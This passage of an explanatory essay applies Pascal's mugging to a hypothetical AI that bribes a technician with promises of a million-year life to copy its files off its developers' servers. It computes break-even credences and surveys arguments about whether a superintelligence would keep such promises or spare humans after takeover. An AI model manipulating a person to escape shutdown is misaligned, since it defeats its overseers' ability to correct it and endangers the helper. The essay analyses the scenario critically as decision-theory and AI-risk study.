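# Offers of indefinite life as a form of Pascal's mugging

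## The argument that an offer of enormous life is worth any price

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger promises an enormous but finite reward in return for something small. He is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than what he asks for. In the usual version, the stranger is a mugger in an alley. An artificial intelligence that needed human help could make the same kind of offer, and the reward might well be a very long life.

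Suppose an AI system runs on a company's servers, where its developers can shut it down. It sends a message to one of the technicians, promising that if she rents a server in her own name and copies its files there, it will in time cure ageing and keep her alive and well for a million years. She thinks this is almost certainly false. She also sees a danger that once the AI had escaped and no longer needed her, it might kill her to keep her quiet. The AI has made her a *survival offer*, which is a promise of greatly extended or indefinite life in return for something the offerer wants.

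The technician has grounds for her suspicion. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a bargain between humanity and a young AI that is indifferent to human preferences. The page concludes that the AI would not honour the bargain once it had grown powerful, in part because it probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake. Someone arguing for accepting the offer can concede nearly all of this, because the argument requires only that the technician is not completely certain her suspicion is right.

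A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability she assigns to it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An online essay, *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, illustrates this with a coin flip that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The expected value of the bet is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1. Declining is worth $0, so someone who goes by expected value takes the bet.

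The values need not be sums of money. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much it counts in a person's choices. Someone may count 2,000 years of life as exactly twice as good as 1,000, or may care much less about the second thousand. The function is bounded if none of its numbers can exceed some ceiling. An *expected-value reasoner* chooses the option with the highest expected value, however small the probabilities involved.

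This is a respectable way to choose. It steers people away from lotteries and casinos, as the essay points out, and over a long run of bets the average result tends towards the expected value. The second reason applies better to the coin flip than to the technician, who has only one offer and one life to stake.

### Pascal's wager and the need for a finite version

The problem is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, whose unfinished notes include an argument for betting on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the argument in stages, one of which counts the prize in lives. Given an even chance of winning, Pascal thought, a person might reasonably stake one life to gain two, and would be foolish not to stake it to gain three. The first bet breaks even, since half of two lives is one life, and the second returns one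 and a half lives on average. But God offers an eternity of happy life, which is an infinite prize, and the chance of winning it no longer needs to be even, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity. The stake is finite, so a person who gives God's existence any chance should wager for Him.

The argument depends on the reward being infinite, and this causes most of its problems. If a small chance of an infinite reward is enough, then the bettor has equal reason to wager for every rival god who might promise one. Half of infinity is also infinity, so someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same infinite expectation as someone who simply does it. So does a person who ignores the question, as long as there is some chance that he will end up a believer anyway. Some critics also doubt that any reward could have infinite value for a human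 being.

A finite prize avoids these problems. Half of it is worth half as much, and two rival prizes cancel only if their sizes and probabilities match. So if an enormous but finite reward could lead to the same conclusion as an infinite one, the standard replies to Pascal would no longer help.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) gave the problem its finite form and its name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three and so on, with that many layers. The stranger's number, which has four arrows, is far larger.

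Yudkowsky was interested in how short the threat is. A common formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. But writing 3^^^^3 takes only a few characters, so the probability of the threat shrinks far more slowly than the number of victims grows. He worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override all its other goals. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but admitted that he had no satisfactory explanation for refusing.

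Some of his readers thought this was easily answered, since the stranger might just as well kill the people because he was paid as because he wasn't, and the two possibilities cancel. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than by chance. With numbers this large, even the slightest tendency towards honesty leaves an enormous expected gain from paying.

Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat, so refusing him may leave the victim worse off than if they had never met, while a person who turns down a survival offer keeps the life she already has.

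### Bostrom's mugger

Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue in which a mugger offers Pascal extra life. That prize makes the dialogue the closest precedent for the technician's problem.

The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will bring him double that amount tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger offers ten times the amount. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the amount, which seems worth accepting at those odds. Pascal still refuses, with good reason, because his estimate of 1 in 1,000 was for a promise of 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay him 20,000, or even to have that much.

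The mugger stops offering money. Pascal measures value in happy days of life, and he counts 2,000 such days as exactly twice as good as 1,000. He does not mind risk, he does not care less about days that lie further off, and his utility function has no upper limit. The mugger now claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of utility. The claim is absurd, but it removes the worry about whether he could deliver what he offers. Pascal gives the powers a credence of one in a quadrillion (a million billion). The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep *any* promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

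That answer loses Pascal his wallet, because he has given the same credence to every possible promise and the mugger can simply choose a large enough number. Pascal values the 10 livres at one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra days, at a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, has an expected value of one day and would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which raises the expected value to 100 days and gives Pascal an expected surplus of nearly 100. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. He wonders whether he is confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

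Bostrom ends the story there, without saying where Pascal went wrong. Russell (2022) continues it in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for the chance that he is mistaken about his own expected utilities.

The small loss of a wallet may make the story seem more harmless than it is, because the same arithmetic would justify much larger losses. If Pascal had 40 years to live, or about 14,600 days, the mugger could have persuaded him to give up all of them at the same credence by making the final promise roughly 150 times larger. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* makes the same point with other demands, such as asking the victim to spread a new cult or help bomb some buildings. The mugger could also come back the next day with another offer.

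### The four premises

Without the alley and the magic, the argument has four premises:

1. The person's credence that the offerer will keep the promise is above zero.
2. That credence does not fall as fast as the promise grows.
3. The value of added life has no ceiling.
4. A person should choose the option with the highest expected value, however small the probabilities.

The conclusion is that, for any finite price, some finite promise is large enough to justify paying it. By the first three premises, the offerer can raise the promise's expected value above any finite price by promising more. By the fourth premise, the person should then pay.

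The argument's first premise is hard to deny. Under the usual rules for revising probabilities, a claim assigned a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A technician with zero credence in the AI's promise would have to keep disbelieving it even after the AI had kept her alive and well for 999,999 years. A very long life also involves no contradiction, whereas a strict atheist may assign God a probability of zero on the grounds that the idea of God contradicts itself.

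Pascal rejects the second premise early in the dialogue, when he trusts a promise of 20,000 livres less than a promise of 100, but he later accepts it by naming one credence for all promises. Whether a sensible person's credence should shrink in proportion to the payoff is a large, separate dispute. In the premise, "grows" must mean growth in value, not in years. The two readings are equivalent for someone who values all years equally, but suppose instead that each tenfold increase in lifespan adds the same amount of value, and that credence falls with the square root of the number of years promised. Credence then falls more slowly than the years increase, and the value of life still has no ceiling, but the expected gain approaches zero as the promised lifespan increases.

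Pascal thinks every extra day is as good as the last, which is more than the third premise requires. If credence stays fixed, the total value just has to keep rising without limit, even very slowly. Only a bounded utility function blocks the argument at this point.

The last premise is the one that people who favor expected value are most likely to accept without noticing how much it commits them to. The examples that make it attractive, such as bets on coin flips, involve probabilities like a half or a tenth, but the words "however small" extend it to cases where the person will almost certainly pay and get nothing.

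The premises also let the offerer ask for anything, as long as the loss is finite. Even if the technician cares a great deal about what an escaped AI would do to other people, a promise of enough years can outweigh that harm if she gives it a finite weight on the same scale as her own years. If she thinks some acts are wrong whatever she stands to gain, she is not choosing by expected value and so rejects the fourth premise.

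### The standard case

An example shows how little the technician needs to trust the AI for the argument to work. Suppose she has 40 years left and values all years equally. The AI promises her N additional years. If she helps and the AI does not keep its promise, she has a 10% chance of dying at once and otherwise lives out her 40 years.

If she refuses, she can expect 40 years. If she accepts and the AI keeps its promise, she gets 40 + N. If she accepts and the AI breaks its promise, she has a 90% chance of 40 years and a 10% chance of none, which is worth 36. Write p for her credence that the AI will keep its promise. The expected value of accepting is then

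p(40 + N) + (1 − p) × 36 = 36 + p(N + 4).

Accepting and refusing are equally good when this equals 40, so that p(N + 4) = 4 and

p = 4 / (N + 4).

This is the *break-even credence*. An expected-value reasoner accepts the offer if her credence is higher than this and refuses if it is lower. When N is large, the 4 in the denominator is negligible, so the break-even credence is about 4/N.

| Further years promised (N) | Break-even credence |
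|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 26 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 250 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 250,000 |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 250 million |
| 40 quadrillion | about 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The AI in the opening example promised a million years. Suppose the technician is 99.999% sure that it will not deliver. Her 1 in 100,000 credence that it will is still above the break-even figure, so accepting gives her an expected 46 years, against 40 for refusing. Yet if she accepts, there is roughly a 90% chance that she lives as long as she would have anyway and a 10% chance that she dies that day. The whole advantage comes from the 1 in 100,000 chance that the AI delivers.

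The 4 in the formula is the number of years she loses, on average, if the AI breaks its promise. If a broken promise meant certain death, she would lose all 40 years, and the break-even credence would be 40/(N + 40), about ten times as high. The AI could bring it back down by making N ten times as large.

The last row of the table uses the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger. To persuade a technician that doubtful, the AI would have to promise her 40 quadrillion years of life, about three million times the present age of the universe.

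## How much life is on offer, and how likely it is to be delivered

The AI in the opening example offered a million years. An offer of "indefinite life" gives no figure. It could mean a body that no longer ages but can still die in a car crash, or a mind with backup copies around several stars, which could last far longer. The technician's break-even credence is about 4/N, so she would have to trust the AI far more to accept the first prize than the second.

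### A cure for ageing

People who stopped ageing would still die of accidents, violence and infections. If the technician's yearly risk of dying stayed fixed at h, her chance of surviving n years would be (1 − h)^n. The sum of these chances over all future years is her expected number of further years, about 1/h. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, she could expect to live about 1,000 more years.

A natural value for h is the risk that young adults face now. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, put an American's chance of dying between the 20th and 21st birthdays at 0.0714%. With h at that value, expected life is about 1,400 years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also gets about 1,400 years, using a risk of 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.

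Expected lifespan depends a good deal on which young adult's death rate is used. Men aged 20 have a 0.1028% yearly risk of death, which would give them about 970 years if it stayed constant. Women between 20 and 25 die at less than half that rate, which would give them more than 2,200 years. The lowest risk in the American table is 0.0098%, for the year after the tenth birthday, and someone who kept that risk permanently could expect to live about 10,000 years. Bostrom considers his own figure conservative, since a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill the young.

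These figures are averages, and many people would fall well short of them. At a constant 0.0714% risk of death a year, half of people would die within about 970 years, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would reach 10,000, and practically nobody would reach a million. To give the technician an expected million years, the AI would have to cut her yearly risk to about 1 in a million, roughly a hundredth of a ten-year-old's risk today.

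### Backups, speed and endless life

One way to get the risk that low is *uploading*, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a computer. Nobody knows how to do this. If it worked, an uploaded person could keep backups, so losing one machine need not kill her.

In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculated how much backup copies would reduce the risk of death. If each copy has a probability µ of being destroyed in some period, and the copies' fates are independent, the chance of losing all k copies in that period is µ^k. Suppose each copy faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and the survivors replace any lost copy before the year ends. The yearly risk of death is then 1 in a million with two copies and 1 in 10^15 with five. Five copies therefore give an expected life of 10^15 years, roughly 70,000 times the present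 age of the universe.

Truly independent copies would be hard to arrange, because a war or a software fault could destroy all of them at once. Sandberg and Armstrong call such dangers common-mode risks and think they are likely to outweigh other risks in practice. If there is a 1 in a million chance each year of losing every copy at once, the technician can expect to live about a million years whether she has three copies or three thousand. In her case the obvious common-mode risk is the AI itself, which would presumably be running the computers.

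An uploaded mind might also run faster than a brain. If the technician's ran 1,000 times faster, she would experience 1.4 million years in 1,400 calendar years. The AI could then deliver the million years it offered, as she experienced them, without making her world any safer than a 20-year-old's is now.

None of these lives is endless. A fixed yearly risk of death, however small, makes death certain in the long run, but a risk that keeps shrinking fast enough does not. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that if the risk falls by a constant proportion every year, an infinite future carries only as much danger as a finite number of years at the starting risk. If the risk begins at 0.0714% and falls by 1% a year, that number is 100 years, and the person has about a 93% chance of never dying.

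Backups could shrink the risk, and a person would need surprisingly few. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number of copies has to grow only with the logarithm of time, at a rate that depends on µ. Suppose each copy again has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and the technician keeps two copies for ten years, three until year 100, four until year 1,000, and one more each time the number of years grows tenfold. The chance that she ever loses them all is about 1 in 100,000.

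Physics probably rules out surviving forever through backup copies. Copies need matter, and the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg and Armstrong add that matter may one day become too unstable to store information at all, which would destroy every backup at once.

A promise of literally endless life would also bring back the infinite prize of Pascal's wager and the problems that come with it. The technician may have a tiny chance of living forever even if she refuses, and Bostrom notes in a footnote that expected lifespan may be infinite both with and without advanced AI once exotic possibilities are allowed. She could not then choose between the options by comparing expected years, so a very large finite promise is more useful to the offerer.

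### What each prize requires

The table gives the break-even credence for five finite prizes. The last column covers the harsher version of the deal, in which a broken promise means certain death.

| What the AI would provide | Further years (N) | Break-even credence in the standard case | Break-even credence if a broken promise means certain death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better medicine, but no cure for ageing | 20 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |
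| A young adult's yearly risk, for good | 1,000 | about 0.4% | about 4% |
| A ten-year-old's yearly risk, for good | 10,000 | about 0.04% | about 0.4% |
| Two independent backups | 1 million | about 4 in a million | about 40 in a million |
| Five independent backups | 10^15 | about 4 in 10^15 | about 40 in 10^15 |

How likely the deal is to kill her matters far less than how much life it offers, which changes the credence she needs by a factor of tens of trillions.

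Bostrom's paper contains the same kind of calculation as the table's last column. He asks whether humanity should build superintelligence, assuming that failure kills everyone at once and success raises the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Building it raises life expectancy if the chance of success is more than 40/1,400, or just under 3%, so on this measure people should tolerate a risk of death of up to 97%. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

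Bostrom's conclusion doesn't apply to the technician's decision. He compares a world that builds superintelligence with one that never does, and success in his model means that the AI turns out well. The technician's AI would have to turn out well after she had helped it escape from the people who could still correct it. She might agree with Bostrom about the gamble society should take and still give this AI a far lower chance of delivering indefinite life.

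### Four things that have to go right

The probability that "this AI will keep me alive for a million years" is easier to judge if the claim is broken into parts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does this for a different question, assigning a probability to each premise of an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. The technician can likewise assign a probability to each step between copying the files and waking up in the distant future.

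The AI can't deliver indefinite life just by having its files on a rented server. It first has to avoid recapture, get money and laboratories, and either become far more capable or build another system that is, while its developers and perhaps rival AIs try to stop it.

The technology also has to be possible. A cure for ageing might be biologically possible, and would be enough for a thousand years. For a million years, the AI would need either uploading or a world in which almost nothing kills people.

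Then the AI has to keep its word every year for as long as she lives. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the AI, or whatever has replaced it, stops looking after her. Her expected life then can't be much more than 10,000 years, whatever the technology allows.

Finally, the person who wakes has to be the technician. If the AI repairs her body, there is little doubt that she is. But if it scans her brain and starts a program, she may wonder whether the program is her. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern of memories and character will say it is, while someone who thinks a person is a particular living body will say the technician died and a stranger woke up with her memories. The same doubt arises each time a backup replaces a destroyed copy. The longest lives on offer depend on backups, so the doubt is greatest for them.

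She can multiply the four probabilities to get her credence, as long as she estimates each one assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. For instance, an AI might be perfectly reliable while its developers can still shut it down, but she needs to know whether it would keep a promise once it was powerful enough to cure ageing.

Here are two sets of numbers for the million-year offer, one that a sceptic might choose and one that a more trusting person might.

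| Step | Sceptical | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gains enough power | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| The technology is possible | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| The AI keeps its word | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The person who wakes is the technician | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| **All four** | **1 in 100 million** | **1 in 200** |

Both columns use invented numbers, but neither is absurd, and they lead to opposite decisions. On the sceptical numbers, accepting gives her an expected 36.01 years, against 40 for refusing. On the generous numbers, accepting gives her more than 5,000. For an offer of a million years, the two choices break even when her credence that the years will be delivered is about 1 in 250,000.

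Thinking that the sceptical numbers are probably right gives her little reason to refuse. Suppose she is 99% confident in the sceptical column and 1% confident in the generous one. Her overall credence is the weighted average of the two products, about 1 in 20,000, and almost all of it comes from the generous column. This is more than ten times the break-even figure, so she should accept. To refuse as an expected-value reasoner, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the sceptical numbers.

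The two products differ by a factor of 500,000. Of that, a factor of 1,000 comes from the third row alone.

### Whether an AI would keep its promise

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a superintelligence would have neither the honour nor the incentive to keep a promise to humans. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they treat human honour as an accident of evolution. Keeping promises benefits people who expect to deal with each other again. But natural selection could not easily produce people who kept their word only when it benefited them, so it gave them a general distaste for lying and cheating. Engineers train an AI differently, by gradually adjusting its parameters to improve its performance, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would happen to produce the same distaste.

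Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people often stop honouring agreements once they become much stronger than the other side. European colonists made treaties with Native American tribes and broke a number of them once the tribes could no longer resist. They admit that the historical record is mixed, since some colonial powers mostly kept their agreements and some rulers generously rewarded the foreigners who had backed them. But those rulers had human emotions about loyalty, and the AI might not have anything similar.

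As for incentive, the AI would need the technician's help only at the start. By the time it was supposed to keep its promise, she would have no way to punish it for failing to. It might foresee this and sincerely want to bind itself in advance, since a believable promise would secure her help. But she can't distinguish an AI that has bound itself from one that only claims to have.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. Only the salesman knows whether the car works. If most salesmen are cleverer than their customers and can see which ones know nothing about engines, they will save the broken cars for those customers. The buyer has to learn to tell good cars from bad ones, since neither hearing more promises nor talking himself into the purchase will help him.

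The example gives good reason to expect a broken promise, but it does less to settle what an expected-value reasoner should do. At those prices the buyer needs to be at least 80% sure that the car works, and he can't be that sure at a suspicious lot full of clever salesmen. The technician is more like a buyer to whom a working car is worth a billion dollars. That buyer would break even at a credence of 8 in a million, and he might well think that 1 salesman in 1,000 was honest.

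In theory, there is a way around the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe research in which they and their colleagues wrote programs that could read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of these, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even when their code is different. An AI facing someone who could inspect it this well would have a reason to become trustworthy, because otherwise it would get no deal. But the technician can't read the AI's mind, let alone the mind of the superintelligence it might turn into. Her decision will be the same whether the AI is honest or not, so it gains nothing by being honest.

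She also can't rely much on how the AI behaves now. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if training has taught them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to stop as the systems become superintelligent. They cautiously compare a promise from the weaker AI to one an adult made at the age of four. The child may have meant it, but few adults would feel bound by it.

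The most obvious reason for hope is that keeping the promise would take so few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humanity alive would probably slow a victorious AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would probably lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. The technician is one person out of several billion, so looking after her alone should take even fewer resources. The AI might therefore keep its promise even if it cared about doing so only slightly.

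Yudkowsky and Soares's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* replies that an AI wouldn't preserve humans merely because doing so took few resources. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Yudkowsky gives another example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. A superintelligence that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy by letting sunlight through to Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he won't send you that much just because you ask.

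But Arnault never promised anyone $77.18. If he had, he might well pay, because a person who cares even slightly about his word has no reason to break it over so small a sum. The argument that an AI would give up little is therefore stronger when the AI is keeping a promise than when it is being charitable. The AI must still give promises some weight, and *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that this is a lot to ask, because making a highly capable AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it share human goals in general.

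An AI that cares only slightly about keeping promises might still not keep the technician alive. If it adds up the value of everything it does and looks for the largest total, it will put each bit of matter to whatever use scores highest, and a weak preference for keeping her alive could lose every one of these comparisons. Needing few resources helps her more if the AI treats a promise as a rule that it won't break for a small gain. Many people have rules like this, and would not kill a neighbour to get a slightly larger garden, even if they loved gardening. Whether an AI would treat promises this way depends on how it weighs its motives as well as on which motives it has.

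Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that an AI might treat people tolerably well without caring about them at all. In his model, an AI wants zinc that humans own and can either buy it or steal it. It buys if humans can punish theft and would find it worthwhile to do so. If they can't, the AI may still hold back because they could flee to a rival AI. An AI with no rivals may take only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

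This helps humanity more than it helps the technician. She has only one thing the AI wants, and once the files are on the server she can no longer withhold it. In Thompson's last case the AI provides its benefit first and gets something in return later, whereas she is supposed to hand over the files today and receive her reward over the next million years. An AI that cured her of some disease before asking for anything would be making a better offer, because she could check at least part of it.

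Another approach, proposed by some people who work on AI safety, is to create or find an AI that would keep its word even when nobody could enforce it, so that humans could trade with it openly. One way this might work is for the AI to have a firm rule against lying and a real ability to commit itself. It could not truthfully accept a good bargain until it had become the sort of agent that would carry out its side. Some humans would probably behave like this, so the idea isn't incoherent.

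The proposal depends on someone testing the AI for honesty before bargaining with it, because a dishonest AI would agree too. Nobody has done this for the technician. The AI selected her, rather than being selected by her from among many candidates, and she has further reason to distrust it because it made the offer without its developers' knowledge.

The case against trusting the AI is therefore considerably stronger than the case for it. Each reason to expect an honest AI depends on either a check she can't carry out or a motive she has no evidence of. She could reasonably put the third factor below 1%, but one in a million would be much harder to justify. The relevant minds don't exist yet, and experts disagree about what they will want. To give odds of one in a million, she would have to think she could make a million equally difficult predictions and be wrong only about once.

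### Muggings and ordinary gambles

A low probability of success does not by itself make an offer a mugging. People often act on very small probabilities without anyone thinking they have been tricked. Arias and colleagues' figures give a 20-year-old American about a 2 in a million chance of dying on any given day. Drivers wear seat belts on short trips where the chance of a fatal crash is much lower than that, and airlines train pilots for engine failures that most will never face.

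One in a million is therefore a cautious threshold. If the technician's credence in the promise is higher, it is the kind of probability that sensible people already take into account. She may still be wrong to accept, but only in the way that a patient can be wrong to choose a dangerous operation.

In the standard case, any promise of less than about 4 million years has a break-even credence of more than one in a million, so nobody who accepts such an offer on these terms is acting on a probability below the line. If an AI offers only to stop her ageing, the gamble is an ordinary one, with a break-even credence between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for any of the lifespans in the life tables.

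The break-even probability falls as the demand gets smaller. If the AI asked for an hour of her time and put her in no danger, a promise of 1,000 years would break even at about 1 in 9 million. Bostrom's Pascal was in this position, since he stood to lose only a wallet. A mugger who asks for little can therefore succeed with a prize that would never persuade anyone to risk death.

Whether a large promise is a mugging depends on the hearer's credence in it. Someone who accepts the generous numbers has a credence of 1 in 200 in the million-year offer, so she faces long odds and an enormous prize, but no paradox. For someone who accepts the sceptical numbers, expected-value reasoning and common sense both favour refusing the million years. But if the AI raises its promise to a billion years and her credence stays at 1 in 100 million, it is now above the break-even figure of 1 in 250 million.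 Expected-value reasoning then favours risking her life on a chance far below any she would normally consider, which makes the offer a mugging.

The technician in the opening example, who was 99.999% sure that the AI would not deliver, falls between these cases. Her 1 in 100,000 is not unusually small, since it is about equal to a 20-year-old's ordinary risk of dying over five days. But it is a guess about a mind that does not exist yet. Statisticians estimate the daily risk of death by counting deaths, and anyone can work out lottery odds by counting the combinations, even when the odds are hundreds of millions to one. The technician could as easily have guessed 1 in 10 million, and the same calculation would then have favored refusing.

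With 10^15 years on offer, even this uncertainty doesn't affect the result. She could divide the sceptical estimate of 1 in 100 million by another million and still be above the break-even credence of 4 in 10^15. The result would change only if the larger promise itself gave her a reason to believe the AI less.

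## Whether belief in a promise should fall as the promise grows

The sceptical technician refused a million years but had to accept a billion, because her credence stayed at 1 in 100 million while the promise grew a thousandfold. Pascal was more careful at first, and trusted Bostrom's mugger less when the offer rose from 100 livres to 20,000. If the technician's credence also falls fast enough as the promise grows, the AI can't persuade her by promising more years.

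### How fast credence has to fall

Suppose her credence in a promise of N years is c/N^a, where c is a constant and a sets how steeply her credence falls. Her expected gain is then N times this, or cN^(1 − a) years. As N increases, the expected gain grows without limit if a is below 1, stays at c if a is 1, and shrinks towards zero if a is above 1. In the standard case she loses 4 years on average if the AI breaks its promise, so for large N she should accept only if the expected gain is more than 4 years.

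The table gives the expected gain in years for someone whose credence in a promise of 1,000 years is 1 in 1,000.

| Years promised (N) | a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 10^15 | 10^12 | 1 million | 1 | 10^−12 |

If a is slightly below 1, she has little protection. The AI has to promise just over a billion years at a = 0.9 and about 10^63 years at a = 0.99. The second figure is absurd, but the AI can promise it just as easily. To defeat the argument's second premise, her credence has to fall at least in proportion to the promise.

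Even then she might accept. If she gave a promise of 1,000 years a credence of 1 in 100, and a were 1, every promise would have an expected gain of 10 years, and she should accept any of them. But the AI could never get her to give up more than 10 expected years, however much it promised, so it would no longer follow that a large enough promise could justify any sacrifice.

The technician could arrive at a = 1 naturally. The AI has to keep its word every year, and she may have no idea how likely it is to do so in any one year. If she treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a probability of 1/(N + 1) that it keeps its word for N years running. But this works only if she gives no weight to the possibility that the AI is perfectly reliable. If she gives that possibility one chance in a trillion, her credence can never drop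 below that, and any promise of more than about 4 trillion years will persuade her.

### One credence for every promise

Bostrom's mugger exploits this kind of minimum when he asks how likely he is to keep any promise he might make. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, defends this reasoning against the philosopher Peter Baumann, who had suggested that Pascal's credence should fall as the reward rises. The post argues that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver a large reward as a small one, so Pascal's credence should depend on the magic and not on the amount.

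One reader replied that your credence in "any promise" is not your credence in each particular promise. Suppose you give the mugger 1 chance in 10^30 of keeping any promise, and he then promises to do an easy card trick. You would now think he'd probably succeed. The post's author answered, correctly, that a card trick doesn't need magic. But the reader was right that Pascal learns something when he hears the number, and could revise his credence. It is less clear that he should revise it by much. If he allows 1 chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will do anything, a large number is evidence against this only if beings who can do anything seldom offer so much.

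An AI without magic is an intermediate case. Stopping ageing and keeping someone alive for a million years require different technology, so the technician's credence should drop between those two promises. It should drop much less between a million years and 10^15, since three more independent backups could cover the difference. It should fall steeply again for promises that extend past the point when matter can no longer store information, until nearly all that remains is her credence that physicists are wrong.

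In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), Pascal gives the mugger a formula for his credence instead of a single number. He complains that naming one number would be like playing a game of saying the higher number, in which whoever goes second always wins. His credence in x days of bliss is 1 divided by 10^6 × (x + 1,000), so his expected gain is less than a millionth of a day however large x becomes, which is far too little to justify handing over his wallet. This is the case of a = 1.

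The mugger then introduces his Boss. Whenever he promises x days, he says, 2^x others like him will silently promise the same. Pascal thinks this is crazy and divides his expected gain by 1,000 quadrillion. The total is still infinite, because the prize now grows exponentially while his credence falls only in proportion to x. Pascal can fix this by replacing x with 2^x in his formula. The mugger objects that Pascal is just choosing formulas that let him keep his wallet.

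Pascal's first formula failed because it depended on the number of days one mugger promised rather than on everything Pascal stood to gain. But the mugger is right to complain that if credence should fall this steeply, there ought to be some reason for it besides the wish to refuse.

### Simplicity

Simplicity might seem to be a reason to believe bigger promises less, since they sound more far-fetched. The usual simplicity rule, which worried Yudkowsky in 2007, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit (a 0 or 1) in its shortest description, so 20 extra bits divide it by about a million. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he worked out how large a number with a short description has to be to cause trouble.

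Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. A hypothesis 332 bits long has a probability of about 1 in 10^100, and a full description of a being who runs our universe as a simulation, including its motives and its own laws of physics, might well be longer than that, so Yudkowsky can refuse. But if the mugger offers a googolplex lives (1 followed by a googol zeros), no story is complicated enough for its improbability to offset the reward, because its description would have to be about a googol bits long.

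Yudkowsky adds that Bostrom's mugger didn't offer enough. A thousand quadrillion is only 10^18, and Yudkowsky is willing to give a random stranger less than 1 chance in 10^18 of having the powers the mugger claims. This is a good answer to a magician in an alley, but a worse one to an AI offering a technology that might exist, because even on the sceptical numbers the technician gave the AI's offer a 1 in 100 million chance.

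For a typical N, a simplicity rule makes credence fall roughly in proportion to the promise. Most numbers near 10^15 have no description much shorter than their 50 binary digits, and halving the probability once for each digit gives about 1 in 10^15. But the offerer picks the number and can choose a round one, which has a shorter description and so gets a higher probability under the rule.

Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate. This would stop the mugger, but he doubted it was true. It would also give people a reason to think the galaxies are small lights painted on a backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real ones.

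### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that simplicity rules have a deeper problem, which arises even if no mugger turns up. His agent feeds a number into its environment and gets a number back. The inputs stand for actions and the outputs for their results. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and doesn't know the rule that connects inputs to outputs. De Blanc assumes that:
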